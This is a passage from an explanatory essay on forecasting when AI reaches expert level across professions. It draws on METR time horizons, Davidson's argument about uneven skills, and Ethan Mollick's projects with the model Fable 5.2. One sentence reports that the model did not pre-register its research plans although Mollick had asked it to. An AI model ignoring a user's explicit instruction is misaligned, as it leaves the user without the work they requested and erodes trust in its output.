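If time horizons for all skills doubled at the same rate, even the range of several orders of magnitude that METR expects would not add many years. At four months per doubling, a skill a thousand times behind the leader would lag by a little over three years, and one 100,000 times behind by five and a half. But if the horizon for the skill a thousand times behind doubled only every 20 months, it would take nearly 17 years to reach the leader's current level.

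According to Davidson, AI has an advantage on tasks where training data is plentiful, results are easy to check and mistakes do little harm. AI might take longer to reach expert level in skills that lack these features. Benchmarks also favour tasks with these features, so researchers have done the least testing on the skills most likely to delay automation.

The difficult skills may also be spread across all professions instead of concentrated in a few. In November 2026 Ethan Mollick, an entrepreneurship professor who writes the newsletter One Useful Thing, called Claude Fable 5.2 "Jagged AGI". He defines AGI as AI that matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks they can do with a computer, and he thinks Fable 5.2 almost meets this definition. The definition leaves out physical work, dealing with people and most actual jobs, since computer tasks are only part of those jobs.

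Mollick gave Fable 5.2 projects in several fields, including a study of what happens when governments change the fee for registering a company. The model chose the question, found the data and wrote the analysis, which took less than an hour of Mollick's time. He judged the result better than he would expect from second-year doctoral students, but not publishable. The paper ran to 182 pages because the model added an analysis in response to every criticism and never cut anything. The model also did not register its plans in advance, though he had asked it to.

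A literature project had a similar weakness. Mollick asked Fable 5.2 for an enjoyable online version of a notoriously hard course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The first version was accurate but dull, and the next was a childish game. The model fixed each problem within minutes, but only after he pointed it out. Mollick isn't sure whether to blame the model's taste or his own instructions.

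These are one user's impressions of projects he chose himself, and no human had fully checked the research results. Still, in both economics and literature, the model produced expert-looking material but was poor at judging what the reader needed. Epoch AI found a similar weakness when models worked on its charts and research plans.

AI could reach expert level in many professions at about the same time if they all require a skill it lacks. Suppose AI can produce the necessary material in software by 2027, in law by 2029 and in education by 2031, but every field also requires good judgement about the result. If AI acquires that judgement by 2027, it reaches expert level in each field at its original date. If it takes until 2032, AI reaches expert level in all three that year, even though tests of the other skills had shown wide gaps between the fields for years. The final step could look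 as sudden as the one Yudkowsky describes, without any sudden advance in the underlying technology.

If each profession lacks something different, the dates could be much further apart than the two years in these examples. Mollick's projects don't show which is more likely, because they show only what one model could do in one month. If the projects were repeated with later models, and experts rated the results without knowing which model produced them, the ratings would show whether the models' judgement is improving as fast as their other abilities.
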